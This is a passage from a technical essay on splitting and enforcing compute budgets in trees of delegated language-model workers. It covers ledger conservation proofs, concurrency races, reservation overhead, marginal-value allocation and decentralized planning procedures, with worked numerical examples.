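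## What stops the tree from exceeding its total budget?

A tree can overspend by exceeding its total budget, or by staying within the budget but using more of it than the answer was worth. Preventing the first takes only bookkeeping, and nobody has to know which questions matter. This matters more now that language models do the work, because a tree can spend money for days while nobody is watching. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no budget limit, and the bill came to $47,000.

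### The conservation condition

A tree stays within its total if every worker obeys one condition: what they use themselves, plus everything they grant, never exceeds their own budget. Write B(w) for the budget of worker w and o(w) for w's own use. The workers c directly below w have their grants as budgets, so the condition is

o(w) + Σ B(c) ≤ B(w).

Let U(w) be everything that w and the workers below w use:

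U(w) = o(w) + Σ U(c).

We want to show that U(w) ≤ B(w) for every worker. A worker at the bottom of the tree grants nothing, so their total use is just their own use, which the condition limits to B(w). Now take a worker further up, and suppose that everyone directly below them stays within budget. Then

U(w) = o(w) + Σ U(c) ≤ o(w) + Σ B(c) ≤ B(w).

We can repeat this step from the leaves upwards until we reach the top worker, whose budget is the total. This works only if every branch ends, which the shrinking budgets guarantee.

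This condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores refunds. In the multiplication example, the top worker's own call and grants add up to 13 on a budget of 12, but the tree used only 6 calls. The sum only needs to count finished subquestions at what they used and open ones at their full grants, as in the running account for parallel questions. If that sum stays within the budget at every moment, the same induction shows that the tree never exceeds its total.

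*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition to six quantities at once, including tokens, tool calls and seconds. The paper's program has the whole plan in advance, so it checks the plan before making any model call. In the worked example, three workers receive all 100 of the parent's tool calls, so the condition holds only if the parent makes none. The proof assumes that each tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget. If the amounts are random, the proof limits only expected use, and a particular run can still exceed the budget.

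In most question trees, workers choose subquestions as they go, so the system has to check each budget grant when a worker makes it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which a parent agent lends each child part of its budget, counted in model calls. The system refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and a child's loan returns to the parent when the child retires. A computer-checked proof shows that the children's limits plus the parent's remaining budget never exceed the parent's limit, but the proof covers only one batch of loans, not later loans and returns. Returns are easy to get wrong, because a parent that got back a whole loan, including calls the child had already used, could lend those calls again.

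All of these proofs are about numbers in a ledger. In a running system, the ledger can be out of date or wrong.

### Children who read the same balance

Suppose three children share a budget of 60 units instead of receiving separate grants. Each checks the balance, makes a call that uses 23 units, and then deducts them. If the children work one after another, the balance falls from 60 to 37 and then to 14, which is too little for the third child to start. If they work at the same time, all three read a balance of 60 before any deduction is made, and together they use 69 units.

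In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran this experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. One unit was a thousandth of a cent. The program estimated each call at 31 units and allowed it only if that estimate fit within the budget. Khan ran one unguarded version and four guarded ones, 30 times each.

| Version | Budget | Children that ran | Spent per run | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no guard | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
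| Shared balance with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets of 20 | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets of 33 | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With a lock, a child reserves 31 units before its call, and no other child can access the balance while it does so. The Rust version with a lock used so little compute because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.

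Khan set the model to answer with almost no randomness, so the 30 runs of each version are nearly identical. They show how the fault works but not how often it occurs. Khan also tried other budgets, and the unguarded version exceeded its budget at 50 but not at 69 or 100, so someone who tested the program only with a generous budget would not notice the fault.

The same fault occurs in real software. Khan collected 110 reports of budget trouble from 21 open-source agent projects and classed 63 as confirmed incidents. Most of the others were requests for budget features or developers' acknowledgements that such features were missing. Eleven reports involved delegation to several agents, which Khan associates with this race. The largest group, with 27 reports, involved retry loops. The counts by cause are rough because two people who sorted the reports agreed only moderately. Khan searched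 for words such as "runaway", so the collection shows that such problems recur across projects but not how common they are.

### One grant that becomes two

A system can also duplicate a budget by accident. Suppose a worker has ten calls, uses one and grants five to a subquestion. The confirmation gets lost, so the system sends the request again, and two workers start on the subquestion with five calls each. The first worker has deducted only one grant and still has four calls. The tree can use 1 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 15 calls on a budget of ten, even though every worker stays within its own limit.

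To prevent this, budget has to move from one worker to another instead of being a number that anyone can copy. Khan used Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that uses a value after handing it over. The compiler rejected all three of Khan's attempts to write the unguarded version this way. But it can only check within one program, so it can't catch a repeated request between two machines. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles that case by giving each transfer an identifier and having the receiver accept each transfer only once.

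Zhu and Wang also consider what happens when two branches share a worker. In a question tree, this could happen if two workers ask the same subquestion and the system answers it only once. If the two workers grant three and four calls from separate budgets, the shared worker can have seven. But if both grants come from the same four calls, adding them gives the shared worker seven calls when only four exist. Zhu and Wang therefore allow budgets to merge only if they have no units in common.

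### Costs that arrive after the call

Model providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and nobody knows how many tokens an answer will take until the model finishes. Suppose a worker has a budget of 100 and has used 95. A program that checks only whether any budget is left will allow another call. If that call uses 20, the worker ends up at 115. If ten workers do this at the same time, the tree can exceed its total by 150.

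Ye and Tan acknowledge this limitation. Their system checks an agent's use after each action and stops the agent if it has exceeded its grant. They tested it on 50 topics, using three agents that researched, analysed and reported on each topic with at most 100,000 tokens between them. They report no violations of conservation, meaning that the grants never added up to more than the total. However, in one run an agent with a grant of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it.

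The induction doesn't guarantee the total in such a run, because it assumes that every child stays within its grant. The run may still have stayed under 100,000 tokens if the other agents used less than they were allowed. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent of the total for unexpected token use. Here that would have been at most 15,000 tokens, slightly less than the 16,000 needed.

The more reliable approach is to reserve the most a call could cost before making it. The program can estimate this maximum from the length of the prompt and the limit on the length of the answer. Khan compared this method with five existing setups on a task in which an agent kept retrying. Some setups counted turns instead of money, and others checked the cost after each call. All five exceeded the budget in 30 of 30 runs, while the Rust program that reserved first never did. A four-line Python counter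 using the same estimates also stayed within budget when there was only one agent, so the improvement came from reserving first, not from using Rust.

### Refunding a worker who is still working

If a worker stops responding, the system has to decide what to do with their grant. The obvious solution, refunding the grant after a wait, can go wrong. Zhu and Wang show this with a budget of two paid requests, one for worker A and one for worker B.

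| Event | Recorded as used | Still in the budget | Requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B spends its unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a request and hears nothing back | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| The system gives up on A and refunds its unit | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| B receives the refunded unit and spends it | 2 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| A's request turns out to have gone through | 2 | 0 | 3 |

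The first two figures add up to two in every row, so checking the ledger would not reveal the mistake. Waiting longer makes the mistake less likely but can't rule it out, because whoever is waiting can't tell a slow request from a lost one. The same could happen with human workers, since someone who seems to have left may still be working on the question.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep a unit reserved until the system knows what happened to it. They replace the simple ledger with one that has separate entries for budget in transit and for requests whose outcome is unknown:

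available + in transit + reserved + outcome unknown + used + written off = total issued.

A unit of budget stays marked "outcome unknown" until a receipt shows how much compute the request used, the receiver confirms that it never accepted the request and will refuse it from now on, or the system permanently counts the unit as used. A timeout alone is never enough to return the unit to the available budget.

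They prove that the tree then stays within its total despite crashes, repeated messages and late replies. The proof assumes that all paid work passes through a gateway that keeps reliable records and never charges more than the reserved amount. To test the design, they checked small cases by computer and deliberately crashed a two-process prototype. These results are good evidence that the rules are consistent with each other, but don't show that they work in a large deployment.

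Zhu and Wang also give a reason to prefer separate grants to a shared pool. Suppose two workers lose contact while one call remains in their shared pool. If each may use it without asking, both might do so. If neither may, the call goes unused until they reconnect. No protocol can avoid this choice. Dividing the pool in advance lets both workers continue, but only with the budget they already hold.

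### The price of reserving enough

Reserving for the worst case ties up budget that other branches could use. In Khan's locked Python version, one child reserved 31 of the 60 units, and the program refused the other two because only 29 remained. The call used only 23, which left 37 units free, enough for a second reservation. If the program had made the second child wait until the unused units were released, two of the three children could have run.

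Khan's default method reserved about six times what a call actually used, on average across 5,190 calls, though the median was only 2.5 times. Suppose a worker has 120 units and each call uses ten. The budget could cover twelve calls, but if each reserves six times what it uses, or 60 units, only two can run at once. If the calls run one at a time, with unused units refunded after each, the worker can make seven. The remaining 50 units could cover five more calls, but the worker can't start another because it would have to reserve 60.

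Something similar happened when Khan added the method to Rig, a real framework for building agents. With a limit of five cents, a single agent completed 22 of 40 tasks. The program refused the other 18, although the agent had spent only about four cents. The completed tasks cost 0.18 cents each on average, so the remaining money might have paid for about five more. But the average reservation was just over one cent, 5.6 times the actual cost, and slightly less than one cent was left.

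Better estimates reduce the waste. A method that adjusts to earlier calls lowered Khan's median reservation from 2.5 to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the prompt's tokens before each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

None of these studies measured how waste builds up in a deep question tree, but safety margins may well multiply. Suppose a worker at the bottom expects to use 10 units and their parent grants 20 to be safe. If the grandparent doubles what the parent needs, and the worker above doubles it again, the tree sets aside 80 units for 10 units of work. Refunds eventually return most of this, but other branches can't use it until then.

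Even a generous reservation can be far too low if it is based only on the visible answer, because models that reason before answering may produce many tokens that the user pays for but never sees. According to Khan, the usual limit on output length doesn't cover these tokens, and there can be five to fifty times as many of them as in the visible answer. Some providers let users limit the reasoning separately. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens would add about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

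Enforcing the budget also depends on the provider accurately reporting what each call used. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budget. Average spending across all sessions was 14 per cent over budget. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by 138 per cent on average. Checking the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23 per cent, but 593 sessions still went over because calls made between checks can exceed the budget before anyone finds the error.

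### Staying within the budget and still wasting it

All of these safeguards work regardless of what the tree accomplishes with its budget. When Khan split 60 units into three budgets of 20, the tree stayed within its limit because no child could make a call. In another test with Rig, four agents shared a pool of five cents and stayed within it. They made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because the program served requests in the order they arrived, regardless of how important each agent's work was.

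A limit can also greatly reduce token use while leaving it unclear whether the lost work mattered. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other reviewing it. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, the agents used about 3,500 tokens per problem on average. With no token budget and up to six rounds, they used about 34,600. The token limit probably stopped few runs, since the average was only 7 per cent of what it allowed. The savings more likely came from having fewer rounds, or from telling the agents how much budget they had left. The agents solved 37 problems in the first setup and 42 in the second, but that difference could be due to chance, so the extra tokens may have been almost entirely wasted.

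The same total can be enough or too little depending on how a worker divides it. If the top worker in the multiplication example had given 11 calls to 300 × 5019 and all of them had gone to needless checks, the tree would have used 1 + 11 = 12 calls. The conservation condition would have held, but the tree would have failed at a task that needs only six calls.

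## What is the best split, and when do local choices reach it?

In the multiplication example, each subquestion needed a known number of calls, but most questions have no such number. Their answers improve gradually with more work, so a worker has to decide when the same budget could do more good on another subquestion. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys a similar problem for computer systems built from several algorithms whose answers improve the longer they run.

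To say what the best split is, let V_v(b) be the value of the best answer that question v can get if its worker and everyone below them use at most b. The worker keeps b_0 for their own work and grants b_1, …, b_k to k subquestions. A function g_v gives the value of the worker's answer, which depends on their own effort and on how good the subanswers are. Then

V_v(b) = max g_v(b_0, V_1(b_1), …, V_k(b_k)),

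where the maximum is over all splits with b_0 + b_1 + … + b_k ≤ b. A worker at the bottom of the tree asks nothing, so V_v(b) is just the value of what they can produce alone. A subquestion's budget affects the parent only through V_i(b_i), so this function is the subquestion's value curve.

If every worker chooses the best split of their own budget, the whole tree uses its budget as well as possible, provided three conditions hold. A better subanswer must never make the parent's answer worse, the workers must know the value curves, and the branches must be independent, so that work in one doesn't change the value of work in another.

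Suppose the budget is divided over the whole tree in the best possible way, but one branch uses six calls and its workers could produce a better answer by splitting those six differently. If they switch to the better split, the rest of the tree has as much budget as before. The parent's answer improves or stays the same, and so does every answer above it. We can therefore work up from the leaves, replacing the split in every branch with the best one for that branch, without making the top answer worse.

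This argument holds for curves of any shape. If budgets are whole numbers of calls, each worker can fill in a table with one entry for every possible budget, using only the tables of the subquestions directly below. With 12 calls in total, each table has 13 entries, from 0 to 12. A worker who could divide the question in several ways would fill in one table per division and keep the best entry for each budget.

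The equation fixes every grant in advance. A worker who sees one answer before choosing the next grant can do at least as well and may do better.

### When the three premises fail

A better subanswer can make the parent's answer worse if the errors in the subanswers were cancelling out. Suppose a city is comparing two transit designs that would cost $100 million and $110 million. Quick estimates omit $20 million of land purchases from both, giving $80 million and $90 million, and the parent correctly picks the cheaper design. If the worker on the cheaper design gets a larger budget, it finds the land purchases and reports $100 million. The other estimate is still $90 million, so the parent now picks the more expensive design. The parent could avoid this by asking whether both estimates cover the same items, but that question would also use some of the budget.

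More budget can also make a worker's own answer worse if the worker doesn't stop in time. In theory, V_v never falls as b grows, because a worker can leave the extra budget unused. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.2% in accuracy per 500 tokens early on, but became less accurate with additional reasoning beyond 12,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000. The experimenters forced the model to continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. The decline therefore shows the harm of having to use a whole budget, but not that a larger limit hurts a model that may stop early.

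Keeping earlier answers can prevent some of this harm. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) split a budget among the steps of a process in which language models plan, write and refine a program. Over 18,000 runs, higher spending went with better scores on easy, medium and hard tasks. However, they scored each run's best program, which they found by running tests. A worker in a question tree often has no such test and may replace a good answer with a worse one.

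Branches that need the same information are not independent. Suppose two subquestions both depend on a population forecast that takes three calls to find, and each then needs one more call. A tree that shares the forecast can answer both with five calls. Workers who plan separately each count the forecast, so their estimates total eight. If only five calls are available, the parent will calculate that the tree can answer only one of the questions.

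A larger problem is whether workers can know the value curves. Real workers misjudge them for several reasons, and the value lost to a misjudgment depends on the shape of the curves.

### The rule of equal marginal values

Suppose the parent's value is the sum f_1(b_1) + … + f_k(b_k), where each f_i is smooth and has diminishing returns. The marginal value of subquestion i is the slope f_i′(b_i), the gain per unit of budget from giving it slightly more.

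If one subquestion has a marginal value of 3 and another has a marginal value of 1, moving a small amount ε from the lower to the higher gains about 3ε and loses about ε. The parent can keep improving the split in this way until the marginal values are equal. At the best split there is therefore some number λ such that

f_i′(b_i) = λ for every subquestion that gets budget, and f_i′(0) ≤ λ for every subquestion that gets none.

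With diminishing returns, any split that meets this condition is the best one. A curve with diminishing returns never rises above its tangent lines, so for any other split c_1, …, c_k of the same total,

Σ f_i(c_i) ≤ Σ f_i(b_i) + Σ f_i′(b_i)(c_i − b_i) ≤ Σ f_i(b_i).

The last step holds because some subquestions gain only the budget that others lose, and no subquestion gains at a rate above λ.

Economists call λ the shadow price of the budget, which is roughly how much one more unit of compute would improve the answer. Workers who know λ can choose their budgets without knowing anything about each other, since each one keeps using compute until another unit would add less than λ. *CODA* (2026) trains language models to reason on this principle, subtracting a penalty for computation from the probability of a correct answer.

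*CODA* shows that harder subquestions should get more compute if, at any given budget, extra compute helps a harder question at least as much as an easier one. This assumption fails when a question is so hard that no available budget would help.

In a tree, the marginal value has two parts. The parent cares about the improvement in their own answer, which is

(improvement in the parent's answer per unit of improvement in the subanswer) × (improvement in the subanswer per unit of budget).

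The worker answering a subquestion may be able to estimate how much one more call would improve their answer, but usually only the parent knows how much that improvement matters. If the call would make the subanswer 5 points more accurate, and each of those points makes the parent's answer a tenth of a point more accurate, the call is worth half a point to the parent. Its value to the top answer is that half point multiplied by a similar factor for each further level up to the top.

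The same rule determines b_0, the worker's own share. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) studies models that must fit both their reasoning and their final answer into one token limit. At the best split, the gain from one more token of reasoning equals the loss from one fewer token for the answer. Giving the answer more than about 256 to 512 tokens made little difference, so the rest should go to reasoning. If the same is true of a worker who only has to combine subanswers, they should keep enough to combine them properly and grant the rest to the subquestions.

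### Ten calls for three leaves

Suppose the question about transit designs has three leaves: construction and maintenance, both under the cost question, and risks, directly below the top question. The top worker has a budget of ten calls, and to keep the arithmetic simple, only the leaves use it. With b calls, construction is worth √5 × √b to the final answer, maintenance 2√b and risks √b. The squares of these coefficients are 5, 4 and 1.

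A curve a√b has slope a / (2√b). Setting this equal to λ gives b = a² / (4λ²), so each leaf's budget should be proportional to its squared coefficient. With ten calls, construction gets 5, maintenance 4 and risks 1. The total value is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, and every leaf has a marginal value of 0.5.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's program finds the price by trial, which also works here. At a price of 0.4, the leaves would use 7.8, 6.3 and 1.6 calls, about 15.6 in total, so the price is too low. At 0.6 they would use only 6.9 in total, so it is too high. Repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to 0.5, where the leaves would use exactly ten.

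Now suppose that each worker just divides their budget in half. The cost question and the risks question get 5 each, and construction and maintenance get 2.5 each. The value is

√5 × √2.5 + 2 × √2.5 + √5 ≈ 8.93.

Splitting the calls equally among the three leaves would have given 9.56. Halving at each level does worse because the least valuable leaf is directly below the top and so gets half the budget.

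Nearly all the loss comes from the top worker. If only the top worker had halved their budget and the worker below had split 5 calls correctly, the value would have been 8.94. Halving loses almost nothing when the weights are 5 and 4, because they are nearly equal. Near the best split, the marginal values are nearly equal, so moving a little budget gains about as much as it loses.

This may be why Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's program still worked with rough estimates. It prompts a language model to estimate how many tokens each step needs to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential quality, then fits a curve. Random errors of around 50% in the curves lowered the average score by 1.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Using one step's curve for another lowered it by 2.6 points, which was too much to attribute to chance. The method was less robust when errors tended to go in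 the same direction across curves. At 50%, such errors removed its advantage over having a model choose the split directly.

### One number for each branch

The top worker doesn't need to know that the cost question has two leaves. If a worker with budget b splits it in proportion to the squared coefficients, the value of the branch is

√((a_1² + … + a_k²) × b).

For the cost question this is √(9b) = 3√b, which has the same form as the curve of a single leaf with a squared coefficient of 9. The worker on costs therefore only needs to report the sum of squares, 9. The top worker compares it with the 1 from the risks question and grants nine calls to costs and one to risks. The worker on costs then splits the nine into 5 and 4. The result is the best split, although neither worker has seen the whole tree.

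The same method works at any depth, because every parent can add up the numbers it receives and pass on the total. The method requires every curve to be a multiple of √b. If maintenance stopped improving after two calls, the value curve for costs would have a different shape that no single number could describe, so the parent would need the whole table.

### Losses at every level

Suppose every question splits in two and the squared coefficients are always 9 and 1. The best split is nine tenths and one tenth, worth √(10b). A worker who halves the budget gets 3√(b/2) + √(b/2), which is

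4 / √20 ≈ 89.4%

of the achievable value. This may seem a modest loss for such a poor split, but if the workers at every level make the same mistake, the losses multiply. A tree with four levels of splits has 16 leaves. If every worker halves, the tree keeps 0.894⁴ = 64% of the achievable value. Value grows only with the square root of the budget, so the tree would need about 2.4 times as many calls to make up the loss.

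A bad split loses more the higher it is in the tree. If only the top worker splits its budget in half, the whole tree loses 10.6%. If a worker just above the leaves does the same, the loss is 10.6% of one small branch. Any spare effort for working out good splits is therefore usually best used at the top.

### How the answers combine

So far the parent has added up the values of the subanswers. Suppose instead that a question has four subquestions with 12 calls to divide among them, and that a worker given b calls succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−b). The best split depends on how the parent uses the answers.

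| Split | All four must succeed | Average number that succeed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-3-3-3 | 0.586 | 3.50 | 0.9998 |
| 6-2-2-2 | 0.415 | 3.23 | 0.9998 |
| 4-4-4-0 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.9998 |

If the parent needs all four answers, leaving one subquestion without budget makes the 12 calls spent on the other three useless. If each answer is useful by itself, the same split still yields 2.81 answers on average. If any one answer is enough, the split makes no difference, because each call halves the probability that all four subquestions go unanswered, whichever subquestion it is spent on. After 12 calls, that probability is always 2^(−12).

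These figures assume the failures are independent, which they may not be when the workers are copies of one another. If there is a one in ten chance that all four workers misunderstand the question in the same way, the parent can't get above 90% however many calls the workers make. The value of the parent's answer then depends on how the failures are correlated, which the four separate value curves don't show.

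When the parent needs every subanswer, the value is a product with one factor per subanswer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule of equal marginal values still applies, but to the logarithm of each factor. The best split therefore depends on how much extra budget improves each subanswer relative to how good it already is, and a weak subanswer gets more budget than it would if the values were added.

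Hamri and Talgam-Cohen compare the two cases using curves that let a step work to some extent with no budget. In an invented example, subquestion X has a 10% chance of a correct answer with no budget, and Y has a 50% chance because the parent can guess. The first small piece of budget raises X's chance at a rate of 0.45 per unit and Y's at a rate of 0.5. If the parent adds the values, that piece should go to Y, which has the higher rate. If both answers must be right, it should go to X, because 0.45 is a much larger gain relative to 0.1 than 0.5 is relative to 0.5. In a product, it is therefore best to withhold budget from subquestions the parent can already answer fairly well.

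### Subquestions that need a minimum

Some subquestions yield nothing useful until they get enough budget. A worker who needs six calls to finish a calculation may have nothing to report after five. If each subquestion needs a fixed amount of compute and has a fixed value, choosing which to answer is a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with limited room.

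Suppose there are ten calls and three subquestions. One subquestion needs six calls and is worth 9, and the other two need five calls each and are worth 7 each. The six-call subquestion has the highest value per call, 1.5 against 1.4. A worker who answers it first has four calls left and can't answer either of the others, so the total value is 9. The best choice is to answer the other two, for a total value of 14.

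Marginal values are little help here. After three calls, each subquestion has a marginal value of zero, which would suggest that none should get more. Setting a minimum value per call doesn't lead to the best split either, whatever the minimum. Above 1.5, no subquestion qualifies. Between 1.4 and 1.5, only the six-call question does, and below 1.4 all three do, which would take 16 calls.

The recursive equation still works because it doesn't require smooth curves. A worker can fill in a table by taking the subquestions one at a time and checking, for each possible budget, whether including the next one would increase the value. This is quick with a few subquestions and a budget of a few hundred calls. But the parent needs the full table. For example, if one worker handles the two five-call questions, that branch has a value of 0 with up to four calls, 7 with five to nine, and 14 with ten.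 At six calls its marginal value is zero, even though four more calls would double its value.

Reasoning by language models seems to fall somewhere between smooth improvement and all or nothing. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found that a small mathematics model gained almost nothing from reasoning tokens up to some threshold. Beyond it, accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off. They describe the value of t tokens as zero below a threshold τ, and above it as

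α(t − τ) × e^(−β(t − τ)),

where α sets how fast the value first rises and β how soon it stops rising. With these curves, all questions that get tokens should still have the same marginal value λ. But each must also be worth more than λt, the price of all its tokens, including those used before reaching the threshold. Otherwise it should get none.

When tokens were scarce, this method answered up to three times as many questions correctly as an equal split. The questions were separate problems whose scores were added together, so giving up on those that needed the most tokens left more for the rest. But in a question tree, giving up on a necessary subquestion makes the parent's answer worthless. If the parent doesn't have enough tokens for all the necessary subquestions, it should give tokens to none of them and return its budget.

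Wan and colleagues argue that some price always uses up the budget exactly, because each question gets fewer tokens as the price rises. They overlook the price at which a question's allocation falls suddenly to zero, as in the knapsack example. This hardly matters for a batch of 500 questions, since each uses a tiny part of the budget, but a worker with three subquestions could leave a large part of the budget unused.

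### Letting a centre revise its quotas

A parent who doesn't know the curves could still find a good split by trying one and asking the workers below how much extra budget would improve their answers. *Two-Level Planning* (Kornai and Liptak, 1965) applies this approach to a planned economy, dividing the national planning problem between a centre and several sectors. The centre proposes a quota of each resource for every sector. Each sector works out its best plan under those quotas and reports a shadow price for each resource, which is how much its output would rise with one more unit. The centre then shifts each resource towards the sectors that reported the highest prices for it and asks again.

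In the transit example, the top worker might start with equal quotas and go through three rounds.

| Quota for costs | Quota for risks | Marginal value, costs | Marginal value, risks | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 8.94 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 9.90 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.00 |

The reported prices show which way to move budget but not how much to move. If the top worker had changed the split to 9.5 and 0.5, the prices would have been 0.49 and 0.71, and it would have had to move some budget back. Kornai and Liptak handled this by treating the procedure as a game between the centre and the sectors, in which each side repeatedly responds to the average of the other's past moves. The resulting plan approaches the best one but may never reach it.

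A reported marginal value can also be correct for the present quota and wrong for a slightly larger one. Suppose each call to a subquestion is worth 2 up to the fourth call and nothing after that. With a quota of three, the worker truthfully reports a marginal value of 2. If the centre then adds six calls, five of them are wasted. *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures* (Lacaze, 1978) avoids this problem by using each marginal value only within the range where it is valid. In a question tree, the worker could report "2 per call, for one more call".

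Weitzman (1970), in *Iterative Multilevel Planning with Production Targets*, argued that managers usually don't know everything their firm could produce, but can work out what they would do if given a specific target. This is a reason to use several rounds instead of asking for the whole value curve at once. In Weitzman's procedure, the centre starts with an optimistic estimate of what each firm can produce and sets targets from it. A firm that can't meet its target replies with the best it can do and the trade-offs it faces near that point. Each reply rules out some plans the centre wrongly thought possible, so the centre's estimate of the best possible result can only fall or stay the same.

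A parent can use the same idea to limit how much a better split could gain. After the first round above, the top worker knows the value and slope of both curves at five calls. With diminishing returns, neither curve can rise above its tangent line. Moving all five calls from risks to costs would therefore gain at most 5 × (0.67 − 0.22), or about 2.24, so no split can be worth more than about 11.2. The equal split already achieves at least 80% of the best possible value, so the top worker may decide that another round isn't worth running.

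In a planned economy, the rounds take place before production starts, and the theory assumes they use no resources. In a question tree, they use part of the budget that the parent is trying to divide. If each reply takes one call, three rounds with two subquestions use six of the ten calls. If workers learn their marginal values by doing the work, the parent also can't take back the calls they have already used.

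A procedure based on Ought's top-ups takes less computation. Starting from zero, the parent grants calls one at a time, each to the subquestion that would gain most from it. With diminishing returns, this leads to the best split in whole calls. In the transit example, the tenth call goes to construction, for a gain of 0.53, and the split is again 5, 4 and 1. But the procedure can fail completely if a subquestion needs a minimum number of calls, because the first call to it gains nothing. Weitzman's procedure relies on an assumption similar to diminishing returns, that the set of things each firm can produce is convex.

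### Do shared goals make costs easy to communicate?

All these procedures assume that workers report honestly. In HCH this seems reasonable, since the workers are copies of one person and want the same thing. Participants in an online discussion of HCH disagreed about how much this helps.

One of them argued that economic explanations of waste in organisations depend on people having different interests. In a company, everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own contribution. If we remove these conflicts from the models, most of the waste disappears, so the failures of real bureaucracies may be weak evidence about HCH. Working out how much a choice harms somebody else may take a lot of labour, but HCH has an unlimited supply. This participant asked for a model that predicts serious trouble among workers who share a goal.

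A critic of HCH replied that prices both motivate people and carry information about where resources are useful, and that a group needs this information even if everyone in it has the same goal. The critic had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to claim undue credit, and had still seen plenty of coordination problems.

Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic where the housemates had spent hours each week negotiating safety rules. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that a person took on. The housemates already trusted each other to be honest, but the charge still greatly reduced the time they spent negotiating. The same participant had found that when colleagues put a price on a favour, it was sometimes much higher than expected because the favour had a hidden downside.

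The house is an imperfect test, because the charge also gave each person a reason to take fewer risks. But economists have theories of the kind the first participant asked for. According to *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), Marschak and Radner's book on teams defines a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. In *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, Garicano and Prat (2011) describe research on coordinating people with limited ability to think and communicate, but they call it less developed than the research on conflicting objectives. Weitzman explicitly sets honesty aside in his model, and the centre still needs many rounds to learn what each firm can do.

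The critic therefore seems right that shared goals don't remove the problem. The reply about free labour applies only to the unlimited tree, since under a fixed budget, calls used to explain compute use leave fewer for answering the question. We can't tell from this how large the problem would be in a real question tree, and the startups and the shared house are weak evidence about copies of one person.

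Copies do have one clear advantage, which the critic accepted. If the same model does every job, its designers can work out a detailed way of reporting costs once and use it everywhere, while a human organisation would have to train each new person. In the transit example, all the workers could know in advance to report a sum of squares, but the worker on costs would still have to find out that construction deserves a 5 and maintenance a 4.

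## Why do important subquestions get too little?

A worker has to decide how much budget to give each subquestion, even without knowing how much each one is worth. A subquestion that matters to the final answer can get too little budget for anyone to answer it usefully. This can happen even when the tree stays within its total budget, and without any obvious mistake, because each worker sees only one workspace. Some causes follow from arithmetic. For others, the best evidence comes from language models working through several problems on one budget, because Ought's experiments with question trees didn't compare ways of splitting a budget.

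### Dilution with depth

Suppose a top worker has 1,000 calls and every worker divides their budget equally among five subquestions. If we ignore the calls that workers use themselves, each question gets 200 calls at the first level, 40 at the second, 8 at the third and 1.6 at the fourth, where 625 questions share the 1,000 calls.

The workers' own calls make this worse. If each workspace uses one call and grants are whole numbers, workspaces at the four levels get 199, 39, 7 and 1 calls. A worker at the fourth level can only answer its own question. If a new person takes over after each answer, as Ought preferred, a worker needs six calls to ask five subquestions and read the answers. The grants are then 198, 38 and 6, so a workspace at the third level can ask five subquestions but has no calls left for answering them.

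In general, if each workspace uses c calls and asks q subquestions, the budget at level d is

b_d = (b_{d−1} − c) / q.

Each further level of subquestions needs a total budget about q times as large, where q is the number of subquestions per worker. If q is five, going from 1,000 calls to 5,000 adds only one level.

Dilution does the most harm when an important question is deep in the tree. Its depth depends on how the workers above split the problem, which may have little to do with its importance. For example, a transit plan might be impossible unless one landowner agrees to sell. The question about the landowner gets 200 calls if the top worker asks it directly, but only 1.6 if it comes up under costs, then construction, then land purchases.

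Equal splitting gives important subquestions too little, but real workers may not split equally. In Mosaic, participants decided how much time to pass on to a subquestion, but Ought's account of the sessions doesn't give the amounts.

### Grants that are too small to use

A worker has to read the question before they can think about it, and then has to write an answer that the parent can use. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for this in groups of language models that share B tokens. If K agents each speak in T rounds, the tokens left for each turn are

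max(0, (B − fixed costs of all agents) / (K × T)),

where the fixed costs cover instructions, role descriptions and repeated messages. Say the group has 20,000 tokens and each agent has fixed costs of 2,000. Five agents speaking twice have 1,000 tokens per turn for reasoning, but ten agents have none. The formula describes agents in conversation, but a parent who delegates to several workers faces the same problem with a single round.

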